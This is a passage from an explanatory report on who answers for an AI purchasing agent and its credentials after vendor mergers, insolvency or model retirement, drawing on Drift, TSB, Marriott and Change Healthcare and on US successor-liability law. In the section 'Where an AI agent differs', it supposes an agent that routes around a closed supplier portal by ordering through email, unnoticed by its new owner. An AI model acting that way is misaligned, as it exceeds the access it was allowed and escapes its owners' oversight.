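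Former customers are also harder to warn. Salesloft emailed updates to Drift administrators and posted notices on a page that customers could subscribe to. At a company that has dropped the product, the administrator may have left, and nobody has a reason to read the notices.

### Who has had to answer for the theft

The people whose data the intruder copied were often two companies away from Drift. OneDigital, a financial and insurance adviser, stored client information in Salesforce, which it had connected to Drift. The intruder may have copied names and Social Security numbers between 12 and 18 August 2025, according to a letter from OneDigital (2026). According to a filing with the Maine Attorney General, the theft affected 28,414 people, and OneDigital wrote to them on 8 April 2026, almost eight months later.

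Such a person could try to sue the company that collected the data, the vendor that lost the token or the platform that stored the records. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action against two of these: Salesloft, the vendor, and its customer AppFolio, a property software company. It was filed in a Georgia federal court in October 2025 on behalf of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's customers. The plaintiffs were able to sue both at the outset, and the court may have to decide how to divide responsibility between the two companies.

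A larger group of lawsuits concerns data stolen from Salesforce databases during 2025. In December 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a panel of federal judges, refused to combine 41 of them, most of which were against companies that used Salesforce, such as the insurer Allianz, and not against Salesforce itself. The panel's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) describes the breaches as separate attacks in which someone tricked a Salesforce customer's employees. The intruder who got in through Drift used a different method. In January 2026 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California consolidated 13 class actions against Salesforce itself, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Salesforce moved to dismiss the consolidated complaint on 22 May, and the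 court's docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* shows a hearing set for 29 October 2026. The docket does not show whether the complaint covers data taken through Drift.

### Contract terms that carry responsibility across

A contract can specify who must cancel a token, who pays if they fail to, and whether these duties bind the vendor's next owner, but it cannot cancel the token itself.

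An assignment clause controls whether a party may transfer the contract to another legal entity. Vendors' standard terms often allow the vendor to assign the contract to anyone who buys its business. The retailer should at least require advance notice and the new vendor's written acceptance of the old one's duties, including those covering credentials already held. The retailer also needs the right to assign the contract, because otherwise a competitor that buys its shops might be unable to take over the agent's subscription.

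Assignment clauses often have no effect when the vendor gets new owners, because the company that signed the contract still exists. A change-of-control clause covers that case by requiring the vendor to tell the retailer about the new owner and letting the retailer leave without a penalty. The period for leaving should be long enough for the new owner's plans to become clear. Drift's customers heard in early December 2025 that the product was a priority and in early March 2026 that it would be retired. A right to leave within 60 days of the merger closing would have expired about a month before they learned of the retirement. The retailer can avoid this problem by negotiating a separate right to leave if the vendor decides to retire the product.

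An exit assistance clause requires the vendor to keep the service running for a fixed period after notice and to help with the move. For the purchasing agent, the contract should list what the vendor must hand over: the current instructions, the memory file with its year of notes on suppliers, the order logs, and a description of how the agent connects to each system. It should also set a price for the engineers' time, because a customer that negotiates this after giving notice is in a weak position.

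Deletion clauses are common, but they usually concern the customer's data, and deleting a token does not revoke it. If the vendor deletes its copy of the agent's email token, the email provider will still accept any other copy, including a backup or a stolen one. Revoking the token at the email provider stops every copy from working. The contract should therefore require the vendor to list every credential it holds for the retailer, with the service that issued it, and to confirm in writing when it has deleted its copies. This duty has to survive the end of the contract, because that is when the retailer needs the list and the confirmation.

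The retailer should still revoke credentials itself wherever it can. If a vendor breaks its promise to revoke a key, the retailer can claim damages, but the key still works in the meantime. The retailer's bank, email provider and IT department can cancel three of the purchasing agent's four credentials. To cancel the fourth, the key to the suppliers' portal, the retailer needs its own administrator login to the portal.

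In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party keeps a copy of the vendor's software and releases it to the customer if the vendor goes out of business or stops supporting the product. This suits a conventional program better than an agent, because the platform's code may be of little use without the model, which the vendor often rents from another company and has no right to deposit. A useful deposit for the purchasing agent would contain its instructions, settings, memory and recent logs, updated every month or so. It should not contain working credentials, which would let the escrow company spend the retailer's money.

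### When the vendor runs out of money

Insolvency weakens most of these terms because someone has to be able to perform them. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft. In May 2025 it announced it would enter insolvency proceedings after a lender seized about $37 million from its accounts. According to press reports, it owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million for cloud services.

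Builder.ai's collapse shows how quickly a well-funded AI vendor can lose the money it needs to help its customers leave, though it offers little evidence about orphaned agents because the company's main business was building apps. A vendor in that position may have no engineers left to export a memory file. If it also owes money to its hosting company, the logs may disappear before anyone asks for them.

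Bankruptcy law can also override the contract. In the United States, a customer generally cannot end a continuing contract merely because the vendor has filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract allows it. The vendor, or a trustee acting for its creditors, may choose to keep the contract or reject it. It can often transfer the contract to a buyer despite a clause forbidding assignment, including as part of a court-approved sale. If it rejects the contract, the customer can claim damages, but usually only as an unsecured creditor. In English law, the comparable restriction stops suppliers from abandoning an insolvent customer, so a customer can generally still use its right to leave an insolvent supplier.

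Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a customer that holds a licence to a bankrupt vendor's software keep using it after the vendor rejects the contract, as long as the customer keeps paying the royalties. The customer can also enforce a related escrow agreement, but the vendor no longer has to maintain or update the software. A company that only logs in to an agent platform may have bought a service rather than a licence, and the section may then not protect it. A customer that wants this protection should make sure the contract expressly grants a licence.

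The retailer can control the agent's credentials more easily than its software, because the services that issued them are still solvent. Its bank can cancel the payment key whatever happens to the vendor. The retailer should request this early, since the vendor's databases may be sold with the credentials still in them. It may lose the agent for a while, and staff would have to order stock by hand, but it would know that nobody else could order in its name.

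### What European law requires before and during an exit

The European Union has made some of these precautions compulsory for financial companies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover the provider's failure, a decline in its service and the end of the contract. The company must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or bring them in-house.

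Article 30 requires every contract for technology services to provide for the return of the customer's data in an easily accessible format, including if the provider becomes insolvent or closes. Contracts for critical or important functions must also set a transition period in which the provider continues the service while the customer moves away from it.

DORA does not cover the retailer, but it would probably cover a bank that used a similar agent to release payments. In its exit plan, the bank would have to specify which vendor could take over, how long the move would take and how it would make payments meanwhile. More detailed rules under DORA require financial companies to withdraw access rights that are no longer necessary. An exit test that moves the data but leaves the old vendor's tokens working would not meet that requirement.

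The exit plan is DORA's most useful idea for companies outside finance. The customer has to prepare while the vendor is still healthy, and testing the plan can uncover an unknown key or a missing log while there is still someone to ask about it. But no contract can make an insolvent provider continue its service through a transition period. The retailer could copy the approach on a smaller scale by running its shops without the agent for one day a year, with all four credentials suspended.

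The EU's Data Act applies much more widely. Since 12 September 2025 it has given business customers of cloud services, including software delivered online, a right to switch providers. The contract may not require more than two months' notice. Once the notice period ends, the provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch, while keeping the service running and giving reasonable help. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, after which the provider must erase it. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for the switching process.

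The Act lets customers move the data they put into a service and the data their use of it generates, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. The retailer should therefore be able to take the purchasing agent's order logs and supplier notes to a new vendor. The old vendor may argue that the way it converts the retailer's instructions into detailed directions for the model is a trade secret. Without those directions, the new vendor's agent could order differently even if it had every log and note. Services built mainly to one customer's specification are also exempt from some of the switching rules, and these could include agents that the vendor's engineers have heavily adapted.

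The Data Act's duty to erase data does not solve the problem of tokens either. The old vendor must arguably delete its tokens as data relating to the customer, but the Act does not expressly require it to ask each issuing service to cancel its access. A retailer could complete a lawful switch in three months and leave the former vendor's payment key active at the bank.

### When the vendor retires the model

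The agent can also change while the retailer, the platform vendor and their contract stay the same. Developers regularly withdraw older AI models, and the platform then has to run the agent on a newer one. The agent keeps its name, instructions, memory and credentials, but the purchasing manager tested it and decided to trust it with $50,000 a week while it was running on the old model.

A new model may follow the same instructions differently. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same programming problems to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart. The share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52 per cent with the March version to 10 per cent with the June version, largely because the June version had started adding formatting marks around the code. Software that expected plain code would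 have stopped working, even if the new version was no worse at programming.

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones are far more capable, but a better model can still disrupt an arrangement built around its predecessor. The purchasing agent's instructions might say to "avoid running short before holidays". The old model ordered an extra week's stock in December. A new one might identify more holidays in the calendar and order extra stock for each, filling the warehouse even though every order was defensible and under the weekly limit.

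The retailer cannot reinstall a retired model that runs only on the developer's servers, as it often could with an old version of ordinary software, so it has to compare the old and new models before the retirement date. It can feed last year's stock records to both models, without sending any orders, and have the purchasing manager examine the cases where the results differ. If the new model passes, she can start it with a lower spending limit and raise the limit after a few weeks.

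She can do this only if she hears about the retirement in time. The developer's customer is the platform vendor, so the vendor gets the notice first. If the developer gives 60 days' notice and the vendor takes 45 of them to choose a replacement, the retailer has about two weeks to test an agent that spends its money. The retailer's contract should require the vendor to pass on such notices within a few days and make both models available for an overlap period. It should also cover what happens if the purchasing manager has not approved the new model by the deadline. Many platforms would switch the agent to the new model anyway to keep the service running. For an agent with a payment key, the safer default is to stop it until she has decided.

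## What failed IT integrations after mergers show

The best records of what happens to running software when a business changes hands come from conventional IT, where three cases have left detailed public evidence. A British bank moved to its new owner's computer systems, a hotel chain bought a rival whose reservation database already had an intruder in it, and an American health insurer bought a payments company with a poorly protected server. In all three, outsiders could easily find a solvent company to hold responsible, but that company knew too little about the system it answered for.

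### Transitional service agreements

When a company sells one of its businesses, that business usually shares payroll, email and stock systems with the rest of the company. The buyer can rarely replace all of these on the day the deal closes. Under a transitional service agreement, the seller keeps running them for a fee, often for six months to two years. The agreement lists the services, their prices and the date each one ends. The seller typically promises only to run them about as well as it did before the sale.

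The buyer answers to customers and regulators from the first day, but the seller's engineers still hold the administrator passwords, receive the alerts and decide when to install updates. If something breaks, the buyer can complain or claim damages, but it cannot log in and fix it. The seller has little reason to spend money on a system it will soon stop providing.

Suppose the competitor that buys the retailer's shops signs a twelve-month agreement of this kind. It lists "stock replenishment" as a service but doesn't mention that an AI agent does the work. The competitor pays for any bad orders, while the seller's IT department controls the agent's credentials. As long as the shelves are full and nobody complains, staff at both companies may overlook the agent. When the agreement ends, the seller may cancel the credentials and leave the shops without an ordering system.

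### TSB, 2018

TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, relied on an unusually long arrangement of this type. Lloyds Banking Group separated TSB from the rest of its business in June 2014 but kept running its IT, under a contract that could last until July 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in July 2015 through a share sale, so TSB itself remained the responsible company.

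TSB had good reason to leave Lloyds' platform. According to *TSB Case Study*, it had told British competition officials that the platform's rising cost could limit its spending on winning customers. Its contract allowed it either to have another company run a copy of the platform or to move to a different one. An outside assessment recommended the copy in December 2014, and TSB's board confirmed that choice in June 2015. The details of the contract and the decision come from the *Final Notice* (2022) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers.

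Sabadell instead planned to move TSB to its own platform, Proteo, by the end of 2017. In the offer document, Sabadell estimated that the move would save about £160 million a year. TSB's board heard in late 2015 that the migration plan had been "designed back from the y/end 2017 deadline". When TSB adopted a master plan in March 2016, with a migration date of 5 November 2017, it was already three months behind in working out what it needed the new platform to do.

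TSB abandoned the November date in September 2017. Nine days later it announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, although its board did not approve a new plan for almost another month. By then TSB had acknowledged that the original date was "based on very little information", according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks.

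Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built the British version of Proteo and was to run it afterwards, using 85 outside suppliers. SABIS had no experience of managing large numbers of British subcontractors, and TSB did not formally assess at the outset whether it could do the job. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB's board hired to investigate the failure, found that because both companies belonged to Sabadell, TSB had not examined SABIS as it would have examined an outside supplier (Computer Weekly, *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*).

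The new platform ran on two data centres at once, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together under heavy use, but in the weeks before the migration SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB accepted. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB took this decision informally, made no record of it and did not refer it to anyone more senior, because its IT department did not think it was a risk. TSB's main memo on whether it was ready ran to 972 pages and recommended going ahead. A memo on this kind of testing did not explicitly flag the missing test, although the final test report mentioned it.

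TSB moved its customers to a new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The account data arrived intact, but the two data centres had inconsistent settings, and many customers could not use their accounts. On the Monday, only about 10 per cent of internet banking logins succeeded, and 59 per cent of internet banking payments failed. According to press reports, up to 1.9 million customers were locked out of online banking. The BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* describes a couple who waited in a removals van outside their new home because TSB had not released the money for it. TSB could not return to the old platform, which Lloyds was due to disable shortly after the move.

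TSB did not get back to normal until 10 December. The FCA counted 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in compensation. The whole episode cost the bank £366 million, according to Tech Monitor.

TSB's board disputed parts of Slaughter and May's report. The law firm counted 4,424 defects still open when the platform went live, while TSB said that only 98 of the defects in its own count applied to the migration. TSB (2019) also argued that its board had relied on nine successful rehearsals and on assurances from executives and suppliers, none of which suggested a failure on this scale. The board did receive those assurances, but both regulators' later findings support the law firm's criticism of how TSB oversaw its suppliers. They found that SABIS's letter confirming its readiness consisted partly of good intentions and expectations, which TSB had not tested properly.

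The two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 under a British regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a bank. Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015. The fine was for weak oversight, not for his earlier job. He had accepted the letter without investigating enough, and had not made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after problems with services that went live early.

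In TSB's case, therefore, the responsible company was solvent and the responsible person had a clear title and real authority, but this did not make up for an untested platform and an unrecorded decision.

### Marriott and Starwood, 2014 to 2018

In late July 2014 an intruder broke into the network of Starwood, an American hotel company. Marriott, a larger competitor, announced in November 2015 that it would buy Starwood. The intruder was still in the network when Marriott completed the purchase in September 2016. Marriott discovered the intrusion in September 2018, after an alert on Starwood's guest reservation database.

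Marriott had a warning before it paid. Four days after the deal was announced, Starwood told customers about a different breach, in which intruders had spent 14 months in its payment tills and reached more than 40,000 cards. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Marriott reviewed the security failures behind that breach before the purchase closed. Marriott told the British data protection regulator that it could do only limited checks on Starwood's systems.

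Both accounts could be true. A buyer can read a report on insecure payment tills without getting access to the seller's reservation database, especially if the two companies still compete. But lack of access doesn't explain the two years after the purchase, when Marriott controlled Starwood's network. In 2018, investigators hired by Marriott found weaknesses similar to those behind the till breach, including poor monitoring and no multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The FTC describes these findings in its summary of the case, *Marriott International, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (Federal Register, 2024).

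Staff cuts may have made the intruder harder to find. CIO's *Marriott data breach FAQ* reports that most of Starwood's corporate staff, including those who managed IT and security, lost their jobs after Marriott bought the company. Marriott's system was not ready to take bookings for the hotels it had acquired, so Starwood's old system stayed in use for two more years, with few people left who knew it well. The explanation is plausible but comes from the trade press, and regulators did not mention the layoffs in their lists of security failures.

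The intruder accessed about 339 million guest records, including 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers. Fewer than 339 million guests were probably affected, since one guest can have several records.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Marriott £18.4 million in October 2020. Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner Imposes Second Significantly Reduced GDPR Penalty* (2020) explains how the regulator dealt with two arguments that a company might also make after buying a business that uses an AI agent.

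Marriott pointed out that it had hired the consultancy Accenture to help manage the security of Starwood's network. The ICO accepted this but held Marriott "wholly responsible" for the failures during the period it examined. Marriott also argued that it could make only limited checks before the purchase. The ICO agreed that a buyer may be unable to examine a competitor in depth during a takeover, but said the duty to check continues afterwards and is "not time-limited". On that reasoning, a company that discovers an unknown agent two years after a purchase could not defend itself by showing that the seller had not listed the agent.

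The ICO's fine covered only the period from 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, to mid-September. The ICO made no finding about the first 20 months of Marriott's ownership. It first proposed a fine of £99.2 million but later settled on a starting figure of £28 million. It reduced that figure for Marriott's cooperation and other mitigating factors, and again for the effects of the pandemic.

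The American cases took longer. In October 2024 Marriott settled with the FTC and, separately, with 49 states and the District of Columbia. The FTC had no power to fine Marriott for these breaches, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2024) notes, but the states received $52 million. The FTC's order lasts 20 years and requires regular outside security assessments. It also requires Marriott's chief executive to certify the company's compliance, which makes a named person answerable for it in future. The order became final in December 2024, more than ten years after the intruder got in.

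### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, which passes medical claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers, handled about 15 billion transactions a year. It was a listed company until UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought it in October 2022.

Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time, described the attack to two congressional committees on 1 May 2024. On 12 February, criminals used stolen login details to enter a Change Healthcare portal that gave staff remote access to their work computers. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication. The criminals moved through the network and copied data, and nine days after getting in they used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop the attack from spreading. Witty testified that he had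 decided to pay the ransom, $22 million in bitcoin.

UnitedHealth's policy required multi-factor login on every system reachable from outside. Witty told senators that Change was an older company with older technology, which UnitedHealth had been upgrading since the purchase. He said he did not yet know why this server lacked the protection. UnitedHealth had 16 months to apply its policy to the server it acquired with Change, but had not done so.

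The same thing could happen to the retailer's purchasing agent. A company that acquired the retailer might require human approval for any automated payment above $10,000. The rule would have no effect on an agent with a $50,000 weekly limit if nobody told the acquiring company's finance department that the agent existed.

The disruption spread far beyond UnitedHealth. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and medical practices went weeks without being paid. In a survey by the American Hospital Association that March, 74 per cent of hospitals reported effects on patient care. Change's first report to the federal health department, in July 2024, used a placeholder of 500 for the number of people whose data was affected. Change raised the figure to 100 million in October, to 190 million in January 2025 and to about 192.7 million that summer. These revisions suggest that an owner can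 take a long time to find out what an acquired system contained.

It is less clear who was meant to decide about the server. Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired one of the committees, wrote to federal regulators in May 2024 that UnitedHealth's head of security had never worked full-time in security before taking the post in 2023. Wyden argued that it would be unfair to scapegoat the head of security, and that the chief executive and the board should answer for the appointment. The health department opened an investigation in March 2024. Patients and medical practices sued, as did Nebraska's attorney general that December. Neither the federal investigation nor Nebraska's case had led to a penalty by the summer of 2025.

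### Responsibility moves faster than knowledge

People who manage mergers often blame failed integrations on incomplete lists of systems, the departure of experienced staff and deadlines set by the deal. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

| Explanation | TSB | Marriott and Starwood | Change Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner did not know the system well enough | Strong evidence: missing design documents and an untested data centre | Strong evidence: an intruder unnoticed for four years | Strong evidence: a server that did not follow company policy |
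| Staff who knew the system left | Not established; Lloyds ran the old platform | One press report | Not established |
| The deal set a harmful deadline | Strong evidence | Not established; the old system stayed in use for two years | Not established |

Only the first explanation fits all three cases, and a more complete list of systems would not always have helped. Marriott knew that it owned a reservation database and TSB knew that it had two data centres, but neither knew what condition these were in. Similarly, a buyer that finds the purchasing agent on the retailer's agent registry would still have to learn what the agent can spend, whose bank account it uses and whether anyone else has a copy of its keys.

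Migrating a system too early or too late can do harm. TSB moved to its new platform before the platform was ready, while Marriott kept an insecure system running because the replacement was not ready. A buyer could make either mistake with an agent, by rushing it onto a new platform before the transitional agreement ends or by leaving it alone for two years because the shops rely on it for stock.

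The usual explanations miss that in each case the law made the buyer, or the company it had bought, answerable from a fixed date, such as the day a purchase closed or a regulation came into force. Signing a contract on that date does not transfer an understanding of the software. Marriott was still learning about Starwood's database two years after the purchase, and it learned the most important fact from an alert.

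### How often integrations fail

These three cases cannot show how often integrations fail. They are well documented because millions of people noticed the damage and public bodies investigated it. Integrations that go well don't prompt official inquiries. For example, Sabadell had moved seven other banks onto Proteo before it bought TSB, and the FCA mentions those migrations only as background.

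Consultants often fill this gap by claiming that 70 to 90 per cent of mergers fail. A much-quoted source is *The New M&A Playbook* (2011), a *Harvard Business Review* article by Clayton Christensen and three co-authors. It attributes the range to "study after study" but does not name the studies.

An older failure rate, 83 per cent, has a clearer origin. In 1999 the accounting firm KPMG examined large cross-border deals from 1996 to 1998, comparing the buyers' share prices with the trend in their industries about a year after each deal. It found that 17 per cent of the deals had added value, 30 per cent had made no discernible difference and 53 per cent had destroyed value. The 83 per cent therefore counts deals that made no discernible difference as failures. If failure means losing value, the rate is 53 per cent.

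Academic research gives a milder picture. In *Does M&A Pay?* (2002), Robert Bruner reviewed several decades of studies and found that sellers' shareholders usually gained substantially, while buyers' shareholders roughly broke even on average. Many deals may still have been bad, but this average is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all of them fail.

None of these merger failure rates measures how well the companies combined their IT. A merger can disappoint investors because the buyer paid too much, even if every computer system works. Serious IT problems can also go unnoticed in a deal that looks successful. Buying Starwood made Marriott the largest hotel company in the world, and investors had no reason to count the intruder against the deal for the two years it went undetected. The failure rates therefore can't show how often an agent loses its responsible person in a merger.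 Measuring that would require a sample of completed deals, a list of the agents running before each one, and a check on who answers for them a year later.

### Where an AI agent differs

The systems in these cases did not choose their own actions. When TSB's platform could not process a payment, the payment failed and the customer complained. An AI agent may look for another way to finish its task. Suppose the new owner of the shops closes the retailer's account on the suppliers' portal. The purchasing agent still has a company email address, so it could order from the suppliers by email. The shelves would stay full, so the new owner would not get complaints like those that alerted TSB within hours.

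In this respect the agent is more like Starwood's reservation database, which took bookings normally for four years while an intruder had access to it. Customer complaints are a poor way to discover a problem in a system that still appears to work. The new owner would have to check the orders directly, and would need some idea of what normal ones look like.

An agent can also be easier to take over than an old computer system. Its instructions are usually in ordinary language, so a new purchasing manager could read them in a few minutes. Marriott had nothing so convenient when it took over Starwood's database. But the instructions describe what the agent's first owner wanted, and its behaviour also depends on its model and a year of stored notes. The manager would have to compare the instructions with a few months of actual orders before relying on them.

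## Which company inherits liability in American law

TSB, Starwood and Change Healthcare were each sold whole, so old claims against them survived the deal. A buyer that wants a business without its liabilities can try to buy only the assets. American law generally allows this, but the exceptions differ so much between states that the buyer may owe the seller's unpaid bill in New York but not in Texas.

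Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent orders $50,000 of children's clothes on credit. The supplier delivers them, and the retailer's owners sell the business to a competitor before anyone pays the invoice. Who owes the money after the sale depends mainly on the type of deal.

### Share sales and mergers

After a share sale, the retailer still owes the $50,000, and the competitor usually doesn't have to pay it. As the law professor John Matheson explains in *Successor Liability* (2011), the acquired company becomes a subsidiary and remains responsible for its own debts. If it cannot pay them, it goes bankrupt and the buyer loses what it paid for the shares. Creditors can reach the buyer's other property only if a court "pierces the corporate veil", which courts do when a parent company has abused its legal separation from the subsidiary.

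In a statutory merger, the retailer ceases to exist and the surviving company takes on its debts. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 259 of the General Corporation Law (Delaware Code, 2025) provides that "all debts, liabilities and duties" of the merging companies attach to the surviving one. Creditors can enforce them as if the survivor had incurred them itself. The supplier does not have to show that the survivor knew about the invoice.

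A buyer can limit its own liability by creating a new subsidiary and merging the retailer into it, which is called a triangular merger. The subsidiary takes on the retailer's debts, and the parent is not normally liable for them. The supplier can still sue, but the subsidiary may have much less money than its parent.

### The rule for asset sales and its four exceptions

Under the rule for asset sales, the buyer does not take on the seller's liabilities. Matheson illustrates this with a used car whose owner still owes a bank $9,000 on an unsecured loan and injured a pedestrian the week before selling. Someone who buys the car for $9,500 owes nothing to the bank or the pedestrian. In 1890 the US Supreme Court called the same rule for companies "so familiar" that it was surprised anyone would suggest another.

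The seller receives the sale price, which softens the rule's effect on creditors. If the competitor pays $20 million for the shops, the retailer has cash instead of shops and should find it easier to pay the supplier. The supplier may have trouble collecting if that cash then leaves the company.

Courts traditionally recognise four exceptions, in which the buyer is liable for the seller's debts. The simplest is assumption, where the buyer agreed to take on a debt. Buyers often agree to pay a business's current suppliers, because unpaid suppliers may stop delivering. Courts can also infer an agreement from the buyer's conduct. Matheson warns that if a buyer takes on even one obligation not listed in the contract, a court may find that it took on the others too.

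Another exception covers a de facto merger, a deal that is an asset sale on paper but has the results of a merger. Courts look for four features:

- The seller's shareholders become shareholders of the buyer, usually because the buyer pays with its own shares.
- The seller stops trading and dissolves as soon as it can.
- The buyer takes on the debts it must pay to keep the business running.
- The managers, staff, premises and operations carry over.

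Some states require all four, while others weigh them together. In 1989 a federal court in New York found a de facto merger even though the buyer paid entirely in cash.

The exception for mere continuation applies when the buyer is really the same company as the seller, in what courts call a "new hat". In the standard case, the owners form a second company, sell the business to it and carry on as before. The last exception, fraud, applies when the parties arranged the sale to keep property away from creditors. An unreasonably low price is one sign of fraud.

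### Claims against a dissolved company

Before a dissolving company pays its shareholders, its directors must pay the debts they know about or set money aside for them. If they ignore a supplier's invoice, the supplier has a limited time to sue, which in Delaware is three years unless a court extends it. The supplier may also be able to recover from the shareholders, generally up to the amount each received.

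This helps people who already have a claim, but someone hurt after the money has gone is in a much worse position. Delaware law now requires a dissolving company to provide for claims that are likely to arise within ten years, based on the facts it knows. California had no such requirement in 1968, when a small ladder manufacturer closed down.

### The ladder in *Ray v. Alad*

The Alad Corporation made specialty ladders and had a good reputation among commercial and industrial customers. On 1 July 1968 it sold its factory, equipment, stock, trade name and goodwill to a company called Lighting Maintenance. These facts come from the Supreme Court of California's landmark decision in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977).

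The buyer paid more than $207,000 in all. The old Alad got $70,000 at once and a promissory note for almost $114,000. Most of the rest went to its main shareholders, Mr and Mrs Hambly, for consulting work and a promise not to compete. The old company agreed to dissolve as soon as practical and to help the buyer set up a new one with the same name. The contract covered materials on order and ladders that customers were waiting for, but nobody specifically discussed liability for the ladders that Alad had already sold.

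The old Alad filed its dissolution papers on 30 August, less than two months after the sale. The same day, the buyer gave the name "Alad Corporation" to a company it had formed. By then the factory had closed for about a week to count stock and reopened with the same workers, who made the same ladders from the same plans. The buyer's own staff had never made ladders, so Mr Hambly stayed for about six months as a consultant. The same representatives sold to the same customers, and the only sign of a change in the printed material was a redesigned logo.

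On 24 March 1969 Herbert Ray, who was working for a contractor at the University of California, Los Angeles, fell from a ladder made by the old Alad company. That company had dissolved more than six months earlier. Ray sued the new Alad, which had neither made nor sold the ladder, and the trial court ruled for the new company without a trial.

The Supreme Court of California agreed that none of the four exceptions applied. The buyer had not assumed liability for ladders the old company had made, and nobody alleged fraud. There was no de facto merger, because the buyer had paid an adequate price in cash that was available to the old company's creditors. Ray's best argument was mere continuation, since the name, factory, workers and products were the same. But California courts had applied that exception only when the price was inadequate or the two companies had an officer, director or shareholder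 in common, and Ray could show neither.

For an ordinary debt, that would have ended the case. But the court created a new exception for defective products, which is now known as the product-line rule. A company that buys a manufacturing business and continues its line of products, in circumstances like Alad's, is strictly liable for defects in the units the seller made. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

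The court gave three reasons. First, the sale and dissolution had virtually destroyed Ray's chance of recovering from the company that made the ladder. That company had lawfully distributed its assets to its shareholders, and product liability insurance usually covers only accidents that happen while the policy is in force. Second, the new Alad could spread the risk as the old company had, by insuring against accidents and adding the cost to the price of new ladders. Third, the court thought it fair for a company profiting from Alad's good name to accept the burden that came with it.

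The argument about spreading risk depends on the buyer knowing roughly what the seller knew. The new Alad had the design records, the factory workers and, for a while, Mr Hambly. Marriott had much less to draw on after most of Starwood's corporate staff left. A buyer in Marriott's position may still be the only company left to sue, but it cannot easily estimate what the old business will cost it.

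The court sent Ray's claim back to the lower court without deciding whether the ladder was defective. The ruling also does not help the retailer's supplier, because the court distinguished people like Ray from those whose claims the old company could have known about when it dissolved, and an unpaid invoice is plainly such a claim. Whether an AI agent counts as a product is a separate question.

### Continuity of enterprise in Michigan

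Six months before the ladder decision, the Michigan Supreme Court had reached a similar result by different reasoning. In 1964 Harris-Intertype bought the T.W. & C.B. Sheridan Company, a maker of power presses, for $6.38 million in cash. Sheridan changed its name to Nadirehs so that a Harris subsidiary could take the old name, and dissolved within days of the sale. In July 1969 a Sheridan press injured Charles Turner, who lost both hands. His employer had apparently bought the press second-hand the year before.

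In *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co* (1976), Harris, which had bought the manufacturer's business for cash, argued in the Supreme Court of Michigan that it had no connection to the press that injured the worker. It conceded that it would have been liable after a merger, and Michigan law treated a de facto merger the same way. The majority saw no good reason to treat a cash purchase differently, because the manufacturer was gone and an injured worker had nobody else to turn to, however the buyer had paid.

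The majority therefore kept the test for a de facto merger but dropped the requirement that the seller's shareholders become shareholders of the buyer. Under this rule, called continuity of enterprise, a court asks whether the business carried on with much the same staff, assets and operations, whether the seller soon dissolved, and whether the buyer took on the debts needed to keep trading. The majority also gave weight to how Harris had presented the new Sheridan to the public. Harris's lawyers had written that a buyer of goodwill needs "continuity in the eyes of the public", and the majority quoted this against Harris.

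Justice Coleman dissented. She pointed out that Harris had paid enough to satisfy the creditors who existed at the time, and that Turner's claim arose years later. In her view the sale met none of the traditional exceptions.

The two new rules can give different results because the product-line rule depends on the buyer continuing to make the product. Under continuity of enterprise, a buyer may be liable even if it dropped the product, as long as the business as a whole carried on. Michigan has since limited its version. According to the Michigan Bar Journal (2008), a claimant must prove all three elements, and the claim fails if the seller is still available to sue. The law firm Warner Norcross + Judd (2016) reported that the state's Court of Appeals that year described the rule as one for product cases that left the older mere continuation exception unchanged.

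A minority of states follow the continuity-of-enterprise rule or the product-line rule. In *Successor Liability for Defective Products*, Richard Cupp and Christopher Frost counted 12 such states in mid-2006. Five used continuity of enterprise, six used the product-line rule and Mississippi used both. Another 19 states kept to the traditional exceptions, and the remaining 19 had not clearly settled the matter.

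The count is now twenty years old, and it treats some lower-court decisions and federal judges' predictions as settled state law. Cupp had also argued for the wider rules since 1999. Still, the count is useful evidence against a 1997 claim by the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, that a substantial majority of courts rejected those rules.

### The same sale in different states

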